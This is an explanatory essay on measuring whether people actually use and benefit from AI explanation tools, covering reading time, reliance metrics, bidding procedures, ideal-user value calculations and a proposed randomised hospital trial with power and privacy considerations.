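Someone who opens an explanation panel for five seconds could have read it carefully or not at all, depending partly on its length. Adjusted reading time accounts for length by dividing the time the panel was open by the time needed to read it. At four words a second, an 80-word explanation takes 20 seconds to read, so five seconds gives an adjusted reading time of 0.25. For a 20-word explanation, the same five seconds gives 1.0. A chart has no word count, but a developer could ask a few people to study it carefully and use their median time as the standard.

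A short display time is more informative than a long one. Someone who closes an 80-word explanation after two seconds can't have read it all, while someone who leaves it open for a minute may be talking to a patient. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026), a study of explanations for recommendations, recorded how long each explanation was displayed but did not treat that time as a direct measure of attention.

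Researchers also have to decide when to start timing responses. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) displayed explanations word by word and started timing only when the last word was on the screen, so people who read along would have seemed faster than they were. Participants took much longer to respond to the most persuasive explanations, but the type of explanation made no corresponding difference to their overall accuracy.

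### Habit, overconfidence and targets

People can use an explanation tool frequently out of routine. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), 91 people could press buttons to see the evidence for and against a decision. Fifty-seven of them (63%) opened evidence in all four tasks, and most people opened both sides within a few seconds. They may have found the evidence valuable each time, or simply pressed every button. Their selectivity would be zero in either case, so a researcher would have to check whether their decisions improved.

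*Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026) suggests another reason for excessive use. People may keep asking why an AI predicts a bad outcome because understanding the prediction makes them feel able to prevent the outcome, even when they can't. The paper argues from psychology and does not test this idea on AI users.

Infrequent use may be sensible. If a doctor could open the panel only when the AI was wrong, her consultation rate in the example would be 10%, lower than the rate for either tool. But she may also open it rarely because she wrongly believes she understands the AI. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, prior understanding of the tool did not explain why some people hurried through the tutorial, and several of them were overconfident.

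The same problem affects persistence. Suppose staff open 40% of explanations in the first month and 12% in the third, so persistence is 0.3. Staff may be abandoning the tool, but if the rate stayed at 60% for wrong outputs and fell from 38% to 7% for right ones, they are opening fewer explanations only when there is no error to find. The hospital should therefore calculate persistence separately for right and wrong outputs. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, report that researchers have rarely studied how people's reliance on AI develops over time.

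Managers and developers can also inflate how often staff open explanations. A developer can add a pop-up reminder, or move a measurement that doctors need into the explanation panel. A manager can set a target. Suppose staff must open half of tool B's explanations, and they do so by opening another 380 at random. The consultation rate rises from 12% to 50%. Staff now open 77% of explanations for wrong outputs and 47% for right ones, so selectivity falls from 53 points to 30. If they don't read the extra explanations, they catch no more errors than before.

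Staff could game the other measures too. They can leave a panel open to increase their reading time, or enter a careless first answer so that they appear to change their minds. They have less reason to if the hospital uses the figures to compare tools rather than to judge individual staff.

### Changed decisions and appropriate reliance

To measure decision change, the software has to prompt the doctor for a decision after she sees the AI's answer but before she opens the explanation, and again afterwards. If it prompts her for the first decision before she sees the AI's answer, the measured change will combine the effects of the answer and the explanation.

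A changed decision can be better or worse than the original. Suppose doctors open tool B's explanations 120 times and change their decision 36 times, a rate of 30%. If 30 changes correct an error and six introduce one, the net gain is 24 correct decisions. If there are 18 of each, the rate is the same but there is no net gain. Even a net gain may not be due to the explanation, because a doctor who opens it is often already in doubt and might have changed her mind anyway. Randomly deciding when the explanation is available solves this problem.

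Most studies of changed decisions look at the AI's advice as a whole. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formula for the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which a person switches to the AI's answer. In Spillner and colleagues' study of student dropouts, the switch fraction was 42.9%. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that the switch fraction and the weight of advice describe how much people rely on AI, but that it is harder to judge whether they should.

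Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and rejecting its answer when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured this objectively, but under three different definitions. The simplest is based only on the final decision. *Explain To Decide* (2023) notes as a drawback that a person may agree with correct advice only because she had already reached the same answer.

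A newer definition therefore starts from the person's own first answer:

relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong first answer to the AI's right answer ÷ cases in which the first answer was wrong and the AI was right.

Its counterpart, relative self-reliance, is the percentage of times the person kept her first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong. Ideally both would be 100%. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on relative self-reliance, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse.

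When Spillner and colleagues' participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, these rates correspond to a relative AI reliance of 48% and a relative self-reliance of 66%. The 14-point gap between the switching rates resembles selectivity, except that it measures following advice instead of opening explanations.

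An explanation can improve one reliance score while lowering the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only feature-based explanations, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation.

A combined reliance score hides differences between how people respond to right and wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. However, people overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

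*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes following the AI too often or too rarely from following it on the wrong cases. It measures the loss from the second mistake by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but chooses the best cases for it.

They applied this method to an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. In the reanalysis, people did follow it more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions hurt their performance much more. A developer who tried only to make them less trusting would therefore have improved their performance little.

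### Bidding for explanations

When people are asked what an explanation is worth, their answers are prone to hypothetical bias. Economists can avoid much of it with the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, which Chan's second loan experiment used. A participant bids the highest price she would pay and buys at a randomly drawn price if that price is no higher than her bid.

Suppose the explanation is worth $0.30 to her and the random price can be anything up to $1. If she bids $0.50, she will overpay whenever the price falls between $0.30 and $0.50. A bid of $0.10 means she will miss a worthwhile purchase whenever the price is between $0.10 and $0.30. Either mistake costs her 2 cents on average, so she does best by bidding what the explanation is worth to her, but she loses little by bidding carelessly.

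The procedure works only if participants understand it and the transaction is real. *PRISM-X* (2026) asked people to bid for AI subscriptions, explained why an honest bid was in their interest, and checked their understanding with two questions. In *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), people bid up to $15 to use a text of their choice, but nobody had to pay. The paper acknowledges that its bids were hypothetical or only weakly tied to real incentives.

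A bid for AI advice with explanations covers both the advice and the explanations. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), people paid an average of 1.77 game coins for advice with explanations and 1.01 for advice without them, so the explanations were worth an estimated 0.76 coins to them on average.

Even that difference can partly reflect buyers' curiosity. In Chan's registered design, some buyers therefore see the explanation before they make their final prediction, and others see it only afterwards, when it can no longer help. If the first group bid $0.22 on average and the second $0.15 (invented figures), buyers would be valuing the explanation's expected usefulness at about $0.07.

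People must also be able to judge the value of what they are bidding for. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) shows mathematically that the procedure can fail when learning how much they value a product takes effort. An overseer who has never used an explanation tool has to guess its value, and participants in Chan's experiment guessed badly when they held private information. Letting people use the tool for a few weeks before they bid should help.

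One proposal is for a hospital to run the same procedure with waiting time instead of money. The doctor states the longest wait she would accept, say 15 seconds, and the software draws a wait at random. If it draws 10 seconds, she waits that long and sees the explanation, but if it draws 25, she decides without it. This would be safer on practice cases, because denying a doctor an explanation she wants could harm a real patient.

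She should bid separately for each case. Under the cost-benefit model, she might give up a lot of time when she disagrees with the AI and none when she agrees, and a single bid for the whole tool would hide the difference.

### The most an ideal user could gain

An explanation may fail to improve decisions because it contains nothing useful or because people don't use what it contains. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose telling these apart by comparing how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from the explanation with how much real people gain.

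The ideal decision-maker knows how often each combination of evidence and truth occurs, and always chooses the action with the best expected result. Guo and colleagues first compare the best score she could get using everything known about each case with the best she could get treating every case alike. The difference is the most that any explanation could contribute. It depends on the task and is the same for every tool. If it is small, the task is poorly suited to testing explanations.

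A puzzle arises when they turn to a particular tool. Software usually computes an explanation from the details of the case and the AI's output. An ideal user who already has both can learn nothing more from it. Real people can, because they overlook things or don't know what the details imply. Guo and colleagues therefore start from the decisions people make without the explanation:

value of the tool's own information = R(D and E) − R(D).

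R is the ideal user's average score, D is the decision a person made without the explanation, and E is the explanation. The formula measures how much the explanation adds to the information already contained in people's decisions.

In an invented example, doctors get 920 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right with the AI's answer alone. In 50 of the 80 cases they get wrong and 10 of the 920 they get right, the explanation shows that the AI relied on an implausible measurement. An ideal user would reverse the doctors' decision in all 60 of these cases, correcting 50 errors and introducing 10. The explanation could therefore lead to at most 40 more correct decisions.

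Suppose the doctors get 925 cases right when they have the explanation, a gain of five. They have used an eighth of its potential, so the explanation is informative but mostly unused. The hospital can use the log to help find out why. If the doctors opened the panel in only six of the 60 cases with the warning sign, the hospital should find out why they leave it closed, and if they opened it in all 60, why they didn't act on the sign.

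If the sign had instead appeared in 10% of the wrong decisions (eight of 80) and 10% of the right ones (92 of 920), even an ideal user would have gained nothing from it, so training doctors to look for it would have been pointless.

A low value doesn't prove that a tool is useless, because an explanation can also help by drawing the doctor's attention to something they had missed in the patient's record. The calculation also needs plenty of data, because if every case is unique, an ideal user can in effect memorise the answers and appear to make perfect decisions. Guo and colleagues reduce this problem by grouping similar cases and checking the result on cases they had set aside.

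One reanalysis looked at two earlier experiments. In the first, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. The explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own decisions didn't already reflect, so it is unsurprising that they didn't improve accuracy. In the second, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and highlighting the important words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. But highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, so part of the gain may have had little to do with which words were highlighted.

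In a third test, a language model stood in for a human auditor and judged whether another model's training had included toxic comments. It received between one and five features from a sparse autoencoder. Three features contained nearly all the information an ideal user needed, but they raised the auditor's accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and five raised it by 4. The auditor always had the features, so its difficulty was in interpreting them, as was often true of the AuditBench agents.

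The ideal user's gain depends on what counts as a good decision. If a lender scores its staff only on repayment, an explanation showing that the AI penalised borrowers for their race may add nothing to the calculated gain, even though some loan officers would change their decisions because of it. Hullman accepts in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* that a fuller account would have to cover cases where the scoring omits something that matters.

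## A study that would test whether ratings predict use

To find out whether ratings predict use, researchers would have to collect overseers' ratings of several explanation tools and then record how often the same people opened those tools at work. A large group of hospitals could do this roughly as follows, though the numbers in this example are invented.

The hospitals recruit 300 doctors who all use the same AI to help decide which patients go to intensive care. Developers build twelve explanation tools for that AI, perhaps a short and a long version of six kinds of explanation. Each doctor gets four of the twelve at random, so 100 doctors use each tool.

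Each doctor first tries each of her four tools for half an hour on past patients' cases. The explanations appear automatically, so she also rates tools she would never have opened. She rates all four before using any of them at work, so that use can't influence her ratings.

She then works for six weeks with each tool, in random order. She now sees the explanation only if she presses a "Why?" button, and the software logs each press. The hospitals discard the data from the first week with each tool, when she may press the button out of curiosity. At 40 patients a week, the remaining five weeks give each doctor 200 opportunities to open an explanation with each tool, or 240,000 in total.

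Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that a realistic test needs the real task, real data, real users and an analysis that can isolate what the explanations add. Their fraud analysts also said that at work, unlike in the experiment, they learn from regular feedback. Several months of live work would provide that feedback. It would also fill a gap that *A review on objective measurement of usage in technology acceptance studies* found in research on ordinary software, where researchers seldom measure use objectively and almost always neglect how it changes over time.

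### Separating people from tools

Suppose a doctor gives panel A a 5, while its average rating is 4.0. She tends to rate tools 0.4 points higher than her colleagues do, so the remaining 0.6 is her personal preference for A. The analysis should keep these three parts of her rating separate:

log-odds of opening = a + b₁ × tool's average rating + b₂ × doctor's generosity + b₃ × personal preference + role + case difficulty + allowances for the doctor, the tool and the pairing of the two.

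The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), convert a probability p into a number with no upper or lower limit. If b₁ is positive, doctors open better-rated tools more often. If b₂ is positive, doctors who give generous ratings open explanations more often in general. If b₃ is positive, a doctor opens her favourites more often than her other tools. b₃ is particularly useful because it compares each doctor with herself, so it doesn't matter whether she rates harshly or is unusually diligent.

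The allowances stop the model from treating one doctor's 800 cases as independent evidence, which would make the results look far too certain.

The model should include role and case difficulty because they can create a misleading correlation. In the 2023 sepsis experiment, trainees rated the explanations slightly higher than senior doctors did. If trainees also open more explanations, ratings will correlate with use even if they add nothing to a forecast based on role. The researchers should therefore forecast each doctor's consultation rate twice, once from role and case difficulty alone and once with the doctor's ratings added. They should make these forecasts for doctors whose data they left out when fitting the model, since otherwise the model could fit each doctor's habits.

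The comparison between tools is weaker because it has only twelve data points. The study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between average rating and consultation rate only if the true correlation is about 0.73 or higher. The hospitals would have to include more tools to have the same chance of detecting a smaller correlation.

### Noise in the ratings and the logs

As in the sepsis experiments, noisy measurements would make a correlation harder to find. In this kind of research, a measure is reliable if it ranks people consistently (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017, *The reliability paradox*). If the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities of the ratings and the consultation rates are 0.7 and 0.5, the researchers can expect to observe a correlation of 0.5 × √(0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.30. They would need about 87 doctors to have an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with 29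 if both measures were perfectly reliable.

A reliability of 0.5 is plausible for the log. If a doctor opens explanations for 9% of patients in the long run, her rate over 200 patients will typically be off by about two percentage points by chance. If the standard deviation of doctors' long-run rates is also about two points, half of the variation in the logged rates is due to chance. With 400 patients per tool, the reliability would rise to about 0.66 and the expected correlation to 0.34.

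The researchers can estimate the log's reliability by comparing each doctor's rate on odd-numbered and even-numbered cases. They can estimate the reliability of the ratings by asking some doctors to rate the tools again a week later.

Hedge and colleagues tested people twice, three weeks apart, on well-known tasks measuring attention and self-control. Many of the tasks produced a robust average effect but ranked people inconsistently because people differed too little. Similarly, if nearly every doctor opens panel A for about 9% of patients, the study will measure A's popularity precisely but is unlikely to show which doctors like it most. Comparing groups such as trainees and senior doctors doesn't avoid the problem, since *Clarifying the reliability paradox* points out that noise obscures differences between groups too. Measurements of each doctor's selectivity would be noisier still because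 each sees few AI errors.

Logs can also have errors that more cases won't fix. *Estimating Measurement Quality in Digital Trace Data and Surveys* (Cernat, Keusch and colleagues, 2024) compared phone logs with survey answers from about 1,800 people in Germany. The logs were usually the better measure, but they were poor for text messages and photos. In a hospital, a log could miss a doctor who reads the explanation on a colleague's screen.

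Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation. But a hospital that buys tools based on ratings has to use noisy ratings, so it should correct only for noise in the log. In the example, that gives 0.30 / √0.5, or 0.42.

### Results that would count for and against ratings

The researchers should publish their criteria before they collect any data, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. They could use these:

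| Claim | Counts in favour | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors who rate a tool higher open it more | Correlation above 0.2, corrected for noise in the log | Correlation below 0.2 |
| Doctors open better-rated tools more | Correlation across tools above 0 | Correlation below 0.5 |
| Doctors open highly rated tools often | They open tools rated 4 or higher for more than half of the AI's errors | They do so for less than half |
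| Ratings improve forecasts | Adding ratings reduces the average forecasting error by more than 10% | It reduces the error by less than 10% |

A result counts only if the whole 95% confidence interval falls on the stated side. Otherwise the study leaves the claim undecided.

The threshold of 0.2 is low, since at that level ratings barely help to tell which of two doctors uses the tool more. An observed correlation of 0.30 would give a corrected interval of about 0.27 to 0.57, which would count in favour of ratings. A correlation of zero would give an interval of −0.16 to 0.16, which would count against them. A correlation of 0.16, the average for logged use of ordinary software, would leave the claim undecided even with 300 doctors.

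### Whether opening an explanation helps

To find out whether opening an explanation improves decisions, the hospitals could choose one tool and decide at random when the "Why?" button is available. Doctors would see the AI's recommendation either way.

Suppose doctors make the wrong decision in 10.0% of cases without the button and 9.1% of cases with it, and press it in 9% of the cases where they have it. Then

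effect per consulted case = (10.0% − 9.1%) / 9% = 10 percentage points.

In 10,000 cases with the button, doctors open 900 explanations and make 90 fewer errors than they would have without it, or one fewer error for every ten explanations opened.

*Intermediate outcomes in randomized clinical trials* derives this formula for medical treatments that some patients decline. The formula is valid only if the offer affects results solely through consultation. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which reports an experiment with customer service staff at Alibaba, states the same condition for access to an AI assistant. The condition could fail if seeing the button reminds doctors that the AI can be wrong. If that reminder accounts for 0.3 of the 0.9 points, consultation accounts for only 0.6, and the effect per consulted case falls to 6.7 points.

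The researchers should also count every opening as a consultation, however brief. According to *Allowing for missing outcome data and incomplete uptake of randomised interventions*, the method requires that people counted as non-users get no benefit. If the hospitals counted only openings longer than five seconds, and these made up 6% of cases, the formula would attribute the whole improvement to those cases and give an inflated effect of 15 points.

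The 10-point effect applies only to cases where doctors chose to open the explanation. It can't apply to every case, because forcing doctors to read all the explanations would then eliminate every error. Doctors presumably open explanations in cases where errors are more common than average.

*Directional AI Advice* (2026) used this approach for a medical chatbot. Only 17.1% of the patients who were offered the chatbot used it. Using it raised their chance of having a diagnostic test by 16.1 percentage points, about five times the effect of the offer alone.

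### How many cases the test needs

When few people take up an offer, its average effect is small and hard to detect. For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, the number of cases needed in each group is

n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. With 10.0% and 9.1%, n is roughly 16,700, so the trial needs about 33,400 cases. Twenty doctors seeing 40 patients a week each would take 42 weeks to reach that number. If doctors opened the explanation twice as often and it helped as much each time, 4,000 cases per group would be enough. Testing whether ratings predict benefit would be much more expensive, because the hospitals would need a trial like this for each of the twelve tools.

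These figures apply only if the cases are independent. If each doctor either always or never has the button, the hospitals must multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per doctor and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same doctor. With 200 cases per doctor and a ρ of only 0.01, the multiplier is about 3, so each group needs about 50,000 cases, or 250 doctors.

Randomising case by case avoids most of this penalty, because it compares each doctor with herself. But she may apply what she learns in one case to later ones. If explanations teach her to spot the AI's mistakes, her error rate without the button might fall from 10.0% to 9.5%, and the measured benefit would shrink from 0.9 percentage points to 0.4.

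Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show that this kind of adaptation can bias trials that randomise case by case. Only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed dealt with repeated exposure. They propose a "stepped double wedge", in which some people always have the tool, some never do, and others gain or lose it at staggered dates.

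Comparing doctors who have just gained the button with those who have never had it would show its immediate effect. Comparing long-term users with new users on the same date would show how the benefit changes with experience. A third comparison, between doctors who have just lost the button and those who never had it, would show what effect remains without it. If the doctors who lost it make fewer errors, they have learned something from the explanations, as in the pension experiment. If they make more, they may have come to depend on the tool. Each comparison would include fewer doctors, however, so Wang and Baiocchi suggest that small trials may do better to give each participant the tool always or never.

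Trials this large are feasible in some jobs. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes another experiment at Alibaba, in which some of the 647 customer service workers supervised an AI agent. The experiment covered 680,676 chats in August 2024. A hospital would need far longer, so the first good test may well come from customer service or fraud detection.

### Better questions

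The study could also test whether better questions lead to better forecasts. For example, it could question overseers right after a case, before they forget it. Verbeij, Pouwels and colleagues tested this approach with 125 Dutch teenagers in *The accuracy and validity of self-reported social media use measures among adolescents* (2021). For three weeks, the teenagers received questions on their phones six times a day about how long they had used three social media apps in the past hour. They also estimated their use over the previous week and in a typical week, and software logged their actual use.

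| Question | Correlation with the log, between people |
|---|---|
| Use in the past hour, averaged over three weeks | 0.55 |
| Use in the previous week | 0.65 |
| Use in a typical week | 0.59 |

Asking immediately was no better than asking later. On average, the teenagers reported 13 minutes of use in the past hour when the log recorded five, and 19 hours in the past week when it recorded 11. The hourly answers also tracked hour-to-hour changes in each teenager's use poorly (a correlation of 0.32), and they became less valid over the three weeks, probably because the teenagers tired of the questions.

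Self-reports can still be useful for forecasting even when they don't match the logs closely. *Experience sampling self-reports of social media use have comparable predictive validity* (2022) studied 159 adolescents and found that answers given in the moment had about as much predictive value as logs.

The wording of questions about past use may matter somewhat. Verbeij and colleagues asked on how many days people used an app and then how long they used it on those days, and suggest that splitting the question this way made the task easier. Cernat and colleagues found that a seven-point frequency scale worked better than a five-point scale or an open question about duration, but answers to all three correlated very weakly with the logs. Parry and colleagues found no clear difference between scales and single estimates, though only six of their 66 correlations came from scales.

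The software already logs whether overseers open an explanation, so a question right after a case should ask about something the log doesn't record, such as "Did this explanation tell you anything you hadn't already noticed?" To avoid tiring overseers, the software could show the question after one randomly chosen case in twenty.

After the trial, the hospitals could ask doctors about a specific act instead of general usefulness, since answers to specific questions predicted behaviour much better in the birth control study. A doctor could complete the sentence "Of my next 100 patients, I will open the explanation for ___." If she writes 40 but opens only 9, her forecast is 31 percentage points too high. After several rounds, the hospitals might learn that doctors open about a quarter as many explanations as they forecast, and could scale down later forecasts to match.

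No published study appears to have tested scored forecasts for explanation tools, so the 300 doctors should give both ratings and forecasts. The hospitals shouldn't pay for accurate forecasts, because a doctor who had forecast 40 could open explanations she didn't need to reach that number and earn the bonus.

### Costs to staff and patients

Doctors may open more explanations than usual if they know the software logs each one, especially if they think managers will see the results. The effect might fade over several months, and the researchers can check whether the consultation rate drops after the first weeks. Cernat and colleagues note that filling in a questionnaire can also change behaviour. To measure that effect, the hospitals could recruit extra doctors who try the tools without rating or forecasting anything. Similarly, Spillner and colleagues warn that testing whether people understand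 explanations may prompt them to read more closely. Any such test should therefore come at the end.

Logging also affects staff privacy. A record of which explanations a doctor ignored could damage her career or be used against her in court after a patient dies. In the German study, only about 30% of the people the survey company invited agreed to tracking on their own devices, and participants could pause it at any time. If doctors consented at the same rate, the hospitals would have to invite 1,000 to recruit 300. The doctors who agreed might also be unusually conscientious.

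Requiring everyone to take part would avoid this bias, but employees who can't refuse haven't really consented. It would be better for outside researchers to hold the data under code numbers, give managers only group totals, and delete the link between codes and names when the study ends. The hospitals should also promise in writing not to use the log in appraisals.

A more serious drawback of the randomised trial is that it withholds a possible safety aid. If the explanations work as well as in the example, the 16,700 cases without the button will include about 150 wrong decisions that the button would have prevented. Withholding it is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether it helps and the hospitals couldn't install it everywhere at once anyway. An independent committee should be able to stop the trial early if one group is clearly doing worse.

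Doctors without the button should still be able to request an explanation when they are seriously worried about a patient. The analysis can allow for this by dividing by the difference in how often the two groups consult explanations. If doctors open explanations in 9% of cases with the button and request them in 1% of cases without it, the divisor is 8%.

Withholding a tool that people already rely on can also undermine the trial. The research organisation METR (2026) withheld AI from programmers on some tasks to measure how much it speeds them up. It found that the programmers and tasks missing from the experiment could be the ones AI helped most, which obscured the true speedup. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, attributes the problem to programmers who had become unwilling to work without AI. Hospitals should therefore run the trial before doctors get used to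 the explanations.

### What ratings are still good for

Ratings are quick and cheap to collect, so developers can use them to find faults before starting a long study. If eight doctors try a panel and five give it a low score because they can't tell what the red bars mean, the developer should fix the bars. The developer doesn't need to prove that the score predicts use, because the doctors have identified a specific fault that the developer can check.

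Comments are often more useful than scores. When Amarasinghe and colleagues interviewed the fraud analysts, the analysts suggested two improvements that a log of their clicks would not have revealed. They wanted to see how the highlighted features compared with past decisions, to build trust in the explanations over time. They also wanted the software to use the explanations to rearrange the screen, to make the relevant details easier to find.

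Asking people questions can also reveal why they don't use a tool. They may not have noticed the button, for instance, or they may find the panel too slow. Wang and Baiocchi likewise recommend follow-up interviews when the benefit of an algorithm fades, because the decline can look the same whether people trust the algorithm too much or have started to ignore it.
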